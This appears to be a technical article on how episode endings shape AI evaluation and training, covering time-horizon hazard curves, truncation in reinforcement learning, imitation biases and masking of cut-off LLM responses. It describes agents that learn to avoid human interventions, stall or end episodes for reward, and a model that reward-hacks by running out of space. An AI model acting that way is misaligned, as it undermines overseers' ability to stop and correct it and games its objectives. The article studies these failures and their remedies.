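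The formula also gives the horizon at other success rates. For 80%, 2^(−*t*/*h*) must equal 0.8, so *t*/*h* = log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. But across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a constant hazard predicts about three times.

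Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard changes during a task by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ), where *h* is the 50% horizon. If κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

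These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that agents probably don't have a constant half-life. The table shows what each curve would imply for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
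| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 31% |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

The Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and the logistic curve agree on four-hour tasks but differ by a factor of 12 on the 99% horizon. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others, so the data can't show which is right. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" for this reason. METR doesn't publish them and estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

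All these curves also assume that difficulty for an AI agent increases steadily with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

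### Hidden differences between tasks

Hamilton suggests that a falling hazard means an agent that survives the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail later. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't establish this. Each task has only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones rather than following a single task from beginning to end.

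Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent's chance of failing in each hour of human time is a constant 10% on easy tasks and a constant 50% on hard ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
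| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The apparent failure rate falls by almost half, even though it is constant within each group. Hard tasks make up 36% of the successes at one hour but only 9% at four hours, so the combined figures increasingly reflect the easy tasks.

Statisticians call such a hidden difference frailty. The term comes from studies of mortality, in which the frailest people die first, so the survivors seem to become hardier. Ord had mentioned the possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

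Zhao proves more generally that if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 over all tasks is compatible with any κ of 0.6 or more within each task. The hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising without changing the overall curve, so we couldn't tell which from more data of the same kind. The same is true of METR's logistic curve whenever β is below 1, that is, whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

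Hidden differences of this kind are large in METR's data. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Running the same task twice

Running each task more than once can separate hidden differences in task difficulty from a changing hazard. In the example with two groups, the agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks. If all these tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 49% of the time (70% × 70%). The actual figure is 53%, the average of 81% for easy tasks and 25% for hard ones.

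The agent's success rate on two-hour tasks is also 53%. If the hazard is constant, completing a two-hour task is exactly as likely as completing a one-hour task twice in a row. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the two-hour task is harder. An analyst can therefore look for the task length at which one run is as likely to succeed as two consecutive runs of a one-hour task. In Zhao's model this length is 2^(1/κ) hours, where κ now describes the hazard within each task. It is 2 hours for a constant hazard, 1.4 hours if κ is 2, and 4 hours if κ is 0.5.

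Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data, usually excluding runs that ended in fatal errors. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard, and several suggested a rising one. Runs launched together may fail together because of a shared fault, which could make the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore also compared only runs launched at different times. In that comparison, the hazard appeared to rise for all five leading models in the older release and for three of five in the newer one.

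The newer result is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models in that release.

### When longer tasks have harder beginnings

Even with repeated runs, an analyst can infer the hazard within a task only by assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. This could easily be false, because a four-hour task may come with longer instructions and more files, which could make even its first steps harder. Success would then fall faster with task length, and the analyst would mistake this for a hazard that rises during the task. The analyst can't rule this out with METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths.

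Zhao tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments. Each task was a chain of calculations. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. The first half of each long task was identical to a shorter task, and Zhao could check every step. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs per chain at each length.

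In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. That is a drop of 15.5 percentage points on the same steps. In two more experiments with Qwen3-8B, the drops were 9.5 to 14 points. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 steps by 31.5 points.

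The prefix assumption therefore failed every time. The largest cause was longer lists in the prompt, which accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task.

Unfinished runs could have exaggerated the effect. On the 96-step tasks, 69 of gpt-oss-20b's 800 runs gave no readable answer, and 21 of those had used up their token budget. Zhao counted them all as failures, then recalculated the result as if all 69 had completed the first 48 steps correctly. The drop was still at least 22.8 points.

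Recording every step also let Zhao measure the hazard within a run without the prefix assumption. On 48-step tasks in the first experiment, the chance of completing all the steps was 49.5 percentage points lower than the chance that two runs would both complete the first 24. For at least some chains, the second half was therefore riskier than the first, whereas a falling hazard would make it safer. These results show that the prefix assumption needs testing on METR's software tasks, but not that the same happens there, because Zhao's tasks are artificial and use no tools, and the models are small.

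### What a failed long task reveals

A horizon curve helps predict how often an agent will succeed on new tasks like METR's. If the curve gives 20% at four hours, about one in five runs on four-hour tasks of this kind should succeed. But the curve doesn't show when or why the other runs fail. An agent that misunderstands the instructions in the first minute and one that runs out of tokens just before the end both count as failures on a four-hour task.

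The curve is therefore a poor guide to whether to let a long run continue. A run can still have a high chance of failing even when the curve is falling. In the example with two groups, the combined figures imply a 16% chance of failure in the fourth hour, but the chance on a hard task is still 50%. The curve also doesn't show whether a larger budget would have rescued a failed run. Finding that out requires testing the same tasks with different budgets.

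Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints chosen in advance, and include tasks of different lengths that begin the same way. In a software task, one checkpoint might be reproducing the bug. Evaluators could then see how far failed runs got, and whether the same early steps are harder in longer tasks.

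## Ending an episode in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns from its score, so the value that training code gives to the end of an episode can change how the agent behaves as well as where it ranks.

After each step, the agent receives a reward. It learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

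The discount γ is usually slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, each step of delay takes 1% off a reward, and a constant reward of *r* per step adds up to *r*/(1 − γ), or 100*r*, if it continues forever. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward.

### What ending is worth

When an episode ends, the code stops adding rewards. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this is the same as moving the agent to an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where every step earns zero. This zero is a default value, even if programmers never thought about it. Whether the agent does better by ending the episode depends on what it would earn by continuing.

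Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 0.1 for every step it stays active and a bonus of 5 for finishing, which ends the episode. Staying active forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so an agent that maximizes its return never finishes. Even an agent that will finish eventually gains by waiting, because each step of delay earns 0.1 and lowers the discounted value of the bonus by only 0.05. The agent that steered its boat in circles for points instead of finishing the race had a similar incentive.

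Now suppose that every step gives a reward of −1, and a goal worth 10 lies 20 steps away. After discounting, the steps contribute −18.2 and the goal adds 8.3, for a return of about −10. If the agent instead ends the episode on its first step, for example by driving off a cliff, its return is −1. Even driving off a cliff ten steps away gives −9.6, slightly better than reaching the goal. The agent would prefer the goal to ending the episode on the first step only if the goal were worth more than about 21.

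The designer never told either agent to stall or to jump. If episodes lasted forever, adding the same amount to every reward would not change which behaviour is best, because it would change the value of every option equally. When episodes can end, the agent stops receiving the added amount at the end, so a positive amount favours prolonging the episode and a negative one favours ending it.

*ReBound* (2026), which trains agents to drive, shows that if a collision ends the episode, the agent's value estimates cover only the rewards up to the first collision. Crashing therefore loses 10 points for a car that was expected to earn another 10, even if the reward function contains no penalty, and gains 10 points for a car that was expected to lose another 10.

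### Termination and truncation

Termination is an ending defined by the task, such as reaching the goal or falling over. Truncation is an ending imposed from outside the task, such as by a time limit that researchers add to keep training practical.

The difference matters because most algorithms update their value estimates before the full return is known. After each step, they move the current state's estimate towards a target, which usually includes *V*(*s*′), the estimated value of the next state *s*′. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

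| What happens after the step | Target |
|---|---|
| The episode continues | *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) |
| The episode terminates | *r* |
| The episode is truncated | *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) |

At a truncation, the agent could have continued, so the target includes an estimate of what it would have earned.

Consider the agent that earns 0.1 per step, this time with no way to finish. Its true value is 10. If a time limit stops each episode after 100 steps, the correct target at the last step is 0.1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10. Code that mistakes the time limit for a termination uses a target of 0.1 instead. The agent can't see the clock, so all its steps look alike, and one update in 100 uses the wrong target. The estimate settles where

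*V* = 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × *V*

The first 0.99 is the discount, and the second is the share of steps that aren't the last. The solution is about 5.03, so an error in 1% of the updates halves the estimated value. The agent would now accept a bonus of 6 for quitting, although continuing is worth 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between the two endings the "most consequential implementation detail".

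### Real deadlines and convenient ones

A time limit can also be part of the task. If the agent has exactly 300 steps and nothing afterwards counts, reaching the limit is a termination. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent must then know how much time remains, because the same position is worth less near the end.

In one example game, the agent starts in a safe state. It can jump out for a reward of 1, but it can't return, and every later step gives a reward of -1. The best strategy is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe how much time is left can't learn this, so its best option is never to jump.

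The team then tested PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. The time input improved performance on many of them and made training more stable. The advantage was clearest without discounting, where the standard version often got drastically worse. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward and staying upright, the agent with the time input learned to throw itself forward just before a 300-step limit. Without the time input or discounting, the agent learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

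Throwing itself forward makes sense for an agent whose task really ends at 300 steps, but a robot that should keep going would fall over. When a task is meant to continue, short episodes are only a convenient way to expose the agent to varied situations. Pardo and colleagues therefore continue the value estimate past the cut-off, using the truncation target in the table. With this method, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Another agent trained in 50-step episodes to push a cube to a series of targets. In 1,000-step tests, it reached far more targets than an agent trained with standard PPO.

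In a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, what the agent learns depends on the method used. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and training episodes last three steps.

| Training method | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Time limit treated as termination, clock hidden | Head for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it |
| Time limit treated as termination, clock visible | Head for the nearest goal if there is enough time, and otherwise stay put |
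| Time limit treated as truncation | Head for the goal worth 50 |

The second agent is right if the three-step limit is real and the third is right if it isn't, but the first is wrong either way.

Confusing the two endings also harms learning when an algorithm stores past steps and reuses them. As the agent improves, it reaches the time limit at different rates and in different states, so old records become misleading. On a grid with a 200-step limit, Pardo and colleagues found that storing more steps made standard learning much worse. With the truncation target, the agent learned faster and the amount stored made almost no difference.

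The method depends on a reliable estimate for the state where the episode stopped. If every episode starts in the same place and stops early, the agent may never reach later states, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

Another approach is to let episodes run longer, so that less reward is missing after the cut-off. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how much longer. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, the rewards missing after *n* extra steps are worth at most 100 × 0.99^*n*. Reducing that limit to 1 takes 459 extra steps per episode. This avoids relying on an estimate, but it could take a long time in a slow simulation.

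### How Gymnasium separates the signals

For years, OpenAI Gym, a standard library of training environments, made the two endings easy to confuse by reporting both with a single signal called "done". A separate field recorded whether a time limit had ended the episode, but many programmers didn't know about it.

In July 2022, the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, checked the first four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a common training algorithm). Its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the four handled termination and truncation correctly. Since version 0.26, Gym has returned separate signals for the two. The developers rejected a version that would have worked with old programs, because those programs would have kept running with the same error unnoticed.

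The correction changes one variable in the training code. The faulty version multiplies the next state's value by (1 − done), which sets it to zero whenever an episode ends. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* uses (1 − terminated) instead, which keeps the value when an episode is truncated.

Even with two signals, programmers can make mistakes. Training programs often store many episodes one after another, so the entry after a truncated step belongs to the start of the next episode. Using that entry's value would wrongly credit the agent with the value of starting a new episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for these calculations, therefore takes the value of continuing the interrupted episode as a separate input.

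The designer also has to decide whether to signal a termination or a truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash moments later. If the finish is a truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race will continue, which is safer but slower.

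Endings that the agent can cause are harder to classify. The Farama Foundation lists a robot going out of bounds as a possible truncation. But if every episode stops at the boundary, the agent never experiences what happens beyond it, so nothing corrects a mistaken value estimate there. If the estimate is too high, the agent learns to leave the area. A time limit carries less of this risk because it usually stops the agent in states that it also passes through midway through other episodes.

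### Staying or leaving when imitating an expert

In the examples so far, a person wrote the reward function. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called a discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns rewards for steps that look like the expert's.

Let *D* be the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the expert. One common reward is −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative. Another is log *D*, which is never positive. If the code assigns zero reward after an episode ends, the first favours prolonging the episode (survival bias) and the second favours ending it early (termination bias), whatever the expert did.

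*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows how survival bias can keep an agent from imitating an expert even when the discriminator is perfectly trained. In its example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can do the same, or it can return once from state 2 to state 1 before finishing. For an agent that makes this loop, the ideal discriminator gives a reward of about 0.69 for moving to state 2, zero for going back and 1.10 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, while the route with the loop earns 2.44 because the agent is rewarded twice for moving to state 2.

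Survival bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper without any demonstrations, using a discriminator that had learned nothing and always returned *D* = 0.5. The agent still scored around 1,000, a third of the expert's score, because it earned 0.69 for every step it stayed upright. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) also found that the always-positive reward did much better than the others in tasks where better behaviour leads to longer episodes. This advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for the bias.

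The bias does harm when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a robot arm 600 human demonstrations of how to reach or push blocks, and the arm failed completely when trained with the always-positive reward. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that in a spacecraft-landing task, a craft trained with the standard method sometimes hovered over the landing site instead of touching down.

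*DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tests that can reveal both biases. In each, the agent can move back and forth between two states or leave at any time. Each step gives a reward of +1 in the first test and -1 in the second, so the expert stays in the first and leaves in the second, and a good imitator should do the same. An algorithm that always prefers staying fails the second test.

#### A learned value for the end

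Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the automatic zero with a learned reward. After an episode terminates, they add an absorbing state to the record and mark it with an extra input. The discriminator sees this state in both the expert's records and the agent's, and learns a reward *r*ₐ for it. The total for the last step becomes

*r* + γ*r*ₐ/(1 − γ)

If *r*ₐ is 0.69, finishing is worth an extra 69 points. In the three-state example, with the other rewards unchanged, the expert's route would earn 69.7 and the loop 69.0. The loop would earn less because it delays this large reward. With the learned reward, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

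This remedy assumes that a task's endings are all good or all bad. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, 2020) object that only some of a task's endings may be successes. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so an agent can collect most of its reward by ending the episode in the wrong way. The three researchers compared the remedy with a "neutral" reward, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is positive when a step looks more like the expert's and negative when it looks more like the agent's.

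| Task | What ends the episode | Success with absorbing state | Success with always-negative reward | Success with neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the red door | Opening any of four doors | 26% | 93% | 97% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | Opening the blue door | 70% | 83% | 91% |
| Reach the goal | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 76% | 85% | 97% |

The 26% is about what an agent would achieve by opening a door at random, which fits the objection well. Agents trained with the always-positive reward never succeeded on any of these tasks. But each figure comes from only 60 test episodes, and Jena and colleagues used their own version of the absorbing-state method with a different training algorithm.

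The neutral reward is also biased. The discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from the expert, so the agent receives mostly negative rewards at first. If *D* is 0.1, for example, the reward for each step is about −2.2. Kostrikov and colleagues note that agents trained with this reward often learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. Their algorithm combines the neutral reward with the absorbing state. For tasks with several endings, it would be sensible to mark the absorbing state with the kind of ending, so that the discriminator could reward success without also rewarding endings in lava.

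### Learning to avoid human intervention

A person can also end an episode by stopping the agent because it is behaving badly. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested what an agent learns from such stops in Lunar Lander, a game in which it lands a spacecraft, using a simulated expert in place of the person.

In one experiment, researchers took a policy that already had some skill and continued training it with an additional reward of zero at every step, including when the expert intervened. The policy should have stayed as it was. But the code treated each intervention as a termination, and the policy learned to avoid interventions while its success rate collapsed.

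The policy still gained reward by continuing an episode because the training method also rewards it for staying close to its original behaviour and for varying its actions. Termination ended those rewards, so it acted as an implicit penalty. Avoiding intervention is also much easier than landing. In a related test, the expert intervened when the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground, and a policy trained only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground.

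Pronovost and colleagues recommend treating the intervention as a truncation, with the target −*e* + γ*V*(*s*′), where *e* is 1 if the expert intervened and 0 otherwise. If the next state is worth 10 and γ is 0.99, an intervention lowers the target from 9.9 to 8.9. Treating it as a termination would lower the target to −1, in effect raising the designer's penalty from 1 to 10.9.

With the truncation target and the penalty of 1, the full method landed successfully in 99% of test episodes. It still succeeded in 91% when the researchers added so many mistaken interventions during training that 90% of good landings would have been interrupted. These tests used no human supervisors, and the zero-reward experiment covers only one game. But any agent that loses future rewards when it is stopped gains by preventing people from stopping it, even if no one penalizes it for being stopped.

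Agents can still learn from how episodes end after the target is corrected. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recorded data after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards negated. On Hopper, some agents still learned to hop well. The recordings stop when the robot falls, so the longer ones show better behaviour, and the algorithms avoid situations the data doesn't cover. The researchers had removed the steps marked as terminations from the Hopper data, so a value of zero after the end can't explain the result. On a similar task where every recording lasts 1,000 steps, agents trained with the wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour in the recordings.

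### Choosing a value for the end

Counting rewards after an episode ends as zero is right when nothing that happens later matters to the task and the agent has no better way to earn rewards than doing the task. An example is a board game that must eventually end and gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for individual moves. In other cases, the remedy depends on why the episode ends.

| Ending | What to do |
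|---|---|
| Success, in a task that pays for every step | Make the bonus larger than the value of staying |
| Failure, in a task that charges for every step | Add a penalty for the failure |
| A deadline that belongs to the task | Use zero and show the agent the remaining time |
| A time limit added for convenience | Continue the value estimate |
| A human intervention | Continue the value estimate and set any penalty separately |
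| Any ending, when a program learns the reward | Learn a reward for the end, and mark different kinds of ending |

For the agent near the cliff, a penalty of 9 for driving off is enough to make the goal 20 steps away the better choice. A penalty of 99 would work at any distance, since no route can have a total penalty above 100. Subtracting 99 is the same as deducting 1 per step forever after the agent falls.

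A softer option is to continue the episode after a violation but reduce the value of later rewards. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies future rewards by a factor that shrinks as violations get worse. If the factor is 0.4, future rewards totaling 10 drop to 4, but a total of −10 improves to −4, so the designer still has to check whether the expected rewards are positive or negative.

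Designers can also prevent this problem by making every episode the same length, so that an agent can't avoid penalties or collect more reward by changing when the episode ends. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from experts, warns against episodes of varying length because someone has to design the ending conditions by hand for each task. It also acknowledges that stopping once the outcome is settled speeds up training, because the agent spends more of its time in situations where its actions still matter.

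## Training language models on cut-off responses

Developers teach language models to solve mathematics and programming problems by having them practise on tasks whose answers a program can check. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same problem, often 8 or 16. The checker typically gives a response 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training code then compares each response with the rest of its group:

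advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four responses are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

Each response also has a length limit, since long responses take more computing time and can hold up the rest of the batch. Models that reason at length before answering often reach this limit. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues deliberately started training with a short limit of about 8,000 tokens, and roughly 40% of the first responses reached it without giving an answer. In one comparison, starting at 8,000 tokens and later moving to 16,000 gave the same final accuracy as using 16,000 throughout, and saved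 about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

### Three ways to score a cut-off response

The simplest treatment is to score a cut-off response as a wrong answer or give it a penalty. This discourages the model from exceeding the limit, but it also punishes sound reasoning that needed a little more space.

The second treatment is masking, which leaves the response out of the training update, so the model learns nothing directly from it.

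The third is a penalty that grows as the response approaches the limit. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University set a maximum length *L*max and a penalty zone of *L*zone tokens just below it. A response of length *L* receives an additional reward of:

- 0 if *L* is at most *L*max − *L*zone
- (*L*max − *L*zone − *L*)/*L*zone if *L* is inside the zone
- −1 if *L* is above *L*max

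The team capped responses at 20,480 tokens and applied a growing penalty over the last 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. Before the penalty, right answers earn 1 and all other responses earn −1. A right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, earns 0.5. A right answer always earns at least 0, so even a long one beats a short wrong answer, which earns −1. A cut-off response earns −2, so a model that is running out of space does better to guess, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong.

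Both alternatives seemed to help. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, masking raised the score from 30% to 36%. One other change brought it to 38%, and the growing penalty then raised it to 41%. But the team added its techniques one after another, so these figures don't show which of the two would work better alone.

### Finishing and being right

If cut-off responses earn zero, a model can raise its expected reward in two ways. He and colleagues separate them with a simple formula:

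expected reward = chance of finishing × accuracy among finishers

| | Chance of finishing | Accuracy among finishers | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Policy B | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |

Policy A solves five times as many problems, but a score among finishers prefers policy B.

In the Skywork team's main training run, the model first improved by finishing more of its responses. Over the first 100 steps, the share of cut-off responses fell sharply and overall accuracy rose, even though accuracy among finished responses dropped. Accuracy among finished responses began to recover only after that. It may have dropped partly because responses to harder problems began to fit within the limit and were now counted among the finished ones.

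The team then tested whether masking would make the model concentrate on reasoning better instead of just writing less. Masking can happen before or after the code calculates the group mean, and the difference is important. Suppose a group of four has one right answer, one wrong answer and two cut-off responses:

| Treatment | Right answer | Wrong answer | Each cut-off response |
|---|---|---|---|
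| Cut-off responses score zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Masked after the group mean | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Masked before the group mean | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If the cut-off responses are masked after the group mean is computed, they still lower the mean, so the two finished responses have a positive total advantage and training favors finishing. Masking them before computing the mean makes the advantages of the finished responses sum to zero, so the update doesn't favor finishing over running out of space.

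The experiment's results matched what this arithmetic suggests. With masking before the group mean, accuracy on finished responses kept rising, but the share of cut-off responses also rose and overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues call this "a form of reward hacking". Masking after the group mean gave results between those of masking before it and not masking at all.

All three models had the same accuracy on AIME 2024 when the researchers tested them with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which few responses reach. Masking had therefore brought no lasting gain in reasoning, and the model trained without it needed fewer tokens. The team did not use masking in its released models. The first stage of training one of them cut its average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with similar accuracy.

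### Why masking can reward running out of space

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) proves a version of this result for PPO, the training algorithm from the robot-control experiments. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, so it doesn't need a group mean. It reinforces responses that do better than the critic's estimate. If the code drops cut-off responses when training both the model and the critic, PPO maximizes the average reward among responses that finish.

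The proof considers one problem. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes response *y*, *R*(*y*) the reward for that response, and *C* the set of responses that finish within the limit. The chance of finishing, *P*, is the sum of π(*y*) over *C*. The mean reward among finishers is

*M* = Σ π(*y*)*R*(*y*) / *P*

where this sum and those below cover only the responses in *C*. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest.

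1. A critic that sees only finished responses learns to predict *M*.
2. The average update to the model is then the average of (*R*(*y*) − *M*) ∇log π(*y*) over finished responses.
3. By the quotient rule, the gradient of *M* is ∇*M* = Σ *R*(*y*)∇π(*y*)/*P* − *M*∇*P*/*P*.
4. Since ∇*P* is the sum of ∇π(*y*) over *C*, this simplifies to ∇*M* = Σ (*R*(*y*) − *M*)∇π(*y*)/*P*.
5. Since ∇π(*y*) = π(*y*)∇log π(*y*), and π(*y*)/*P* is the probability of *y* among finished responses, ∇*M* is exactly the average update in step 2.

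Training therefore raises *M*, and it raises or lowers the chance of finishing only as a side effect.

A small example shows how this can train a model in the wrong direction. Suppose a model can approach a problem with a quick method that behaves like policy A or a slow one that behaves like policy B, and currently uses each half the time. It finishes 50% of its responses (45% with the quick method and 5% with the slow one), and the mean reward among finished responses is 0.54.

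Finished responses earn an average of 0.50 with the quick method and 0.90 with the slow one. The quick method's average is slightly below the baseline of 0.54, while the slow method's is well above it. The update therefore makes the model use the slow method more, even though that method solves only 9% of problems.

The remedy is to mask cut-off responses only when updating the model and to keep them in the critic's training data. The critic then learns the mean reward over all responses, *V*, and the average update becomes

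∇*M* + (*M* − *V*)∇log *P*

The second term favors finishing whenever finished responses earn more than the average response. In the example, *V* is 0.27, so both methods earn more than expected when they finish. The quick method finishes nine times as often, which more than makes up for its smaller advantage, so training moves the model towards it.

This corresponds to masking after the group mean in GRPO, and it has a similar weakness. If the model never solves a problem, finished and cut-off responses all receive zero reward, *M* equals *V*, and the model has no incentive to finish. The update also remains biased because the model never learns directly from its cut-off responses, and this bias disappears only as those responses become rare.

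The proof assumes a perfectly accurate critic, treats the whole response as a single action, and leaves out PPO's limits on large updates. In practice, PPO evaluates a response token by token, and Zhou and colleagues note that the result may not hold exactly in that setting. The proof explains a tendency, and experiments are needed to measure its strength.

### Testing the remedy

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, on 200 programming problems with graded scores. A batch contained 512 responses, each limited to 32,768 tokens. The critic trained for 30 steps before the model began to change.

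| Cut-off responses dropped from | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The reward collapsed repeatedly |
| Model and critic updates | Reward among finishers rose, the share of cut-off responses approached 100%, and overall reward stayed low |
| Model updates only | Overall reward was highest and fewer responses reached the limit, but the reward dropped suddenly near step 160 |

A developer who watched only the reward on finished responses would have thought the second run was going well while the model almost stopped producing answers.

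Each row describes a single run, and training runs can vary a lot, but other experiments support the main finding. When the team trained on mathematics problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, dropping cut-off responses from both updates again led to more cut-off responses and lower scores. The Skywork team saw the same pattern with a different algorithm and model.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. In the mathematics experiment, the run that masked cut-off responses only for the model kept up with the unmasked run at first but later collapsed. The team's best test scores, again from one run per method and task, are also mixed:

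| Method | Programming | Mathematics | Web-style search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| Masking for the model only | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| Full EasyPPO method | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

In training the critic, the full EasyPPO method also gives less weight to problems on which rewards vary widely, and it uses smaller batches so that one extreme result affects fewer responses. In three runs of the programming experiment with each method, training never collapsed with full EasyPPO but collapsed twice with the masking remedy alone. Keeping cut-off responses in the critic's data corrects its estimate, but didn't by itself make training stable.

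### Why studies of masking disagree

The length limit explains part of the disagreement. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared popular training techniques on two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3. Masking clearly helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens but made little difference at 20,000. They found that cut-off responses at the higher limit were often repetitive or failed to end, while more of those at the lower limit contained reasonable work that was just long.

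This suggests that masking cut-off responses helps when scoring them zero would often be a mistake. Giving a zero to a response that would have reached the right answer with another 1,000 tokens trains the model to avoid good reasoning. A zero is appropriate, though, if the response has repeated the same sentence for 5,000 tokens.

The same team also reports that masking reduced the share of cut-off responses that were stuck in repetition, and suggests that masking helps models learn when to stop. But the masked model also wrote longer responses at the 20,000-token limit, so the share may have fallen because more ordinary reasoning was cut off. The number of repetitive responses per 1,000 attempts would distinguish between these explanations.

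In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia researchers tested masking at four limits while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. It helped noticeably at 8,000 tokens, when about 30% of responses initially reached the limit, and less at 16,000. It made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. The table compares the models trained at the highest limit, tested with two different limits:

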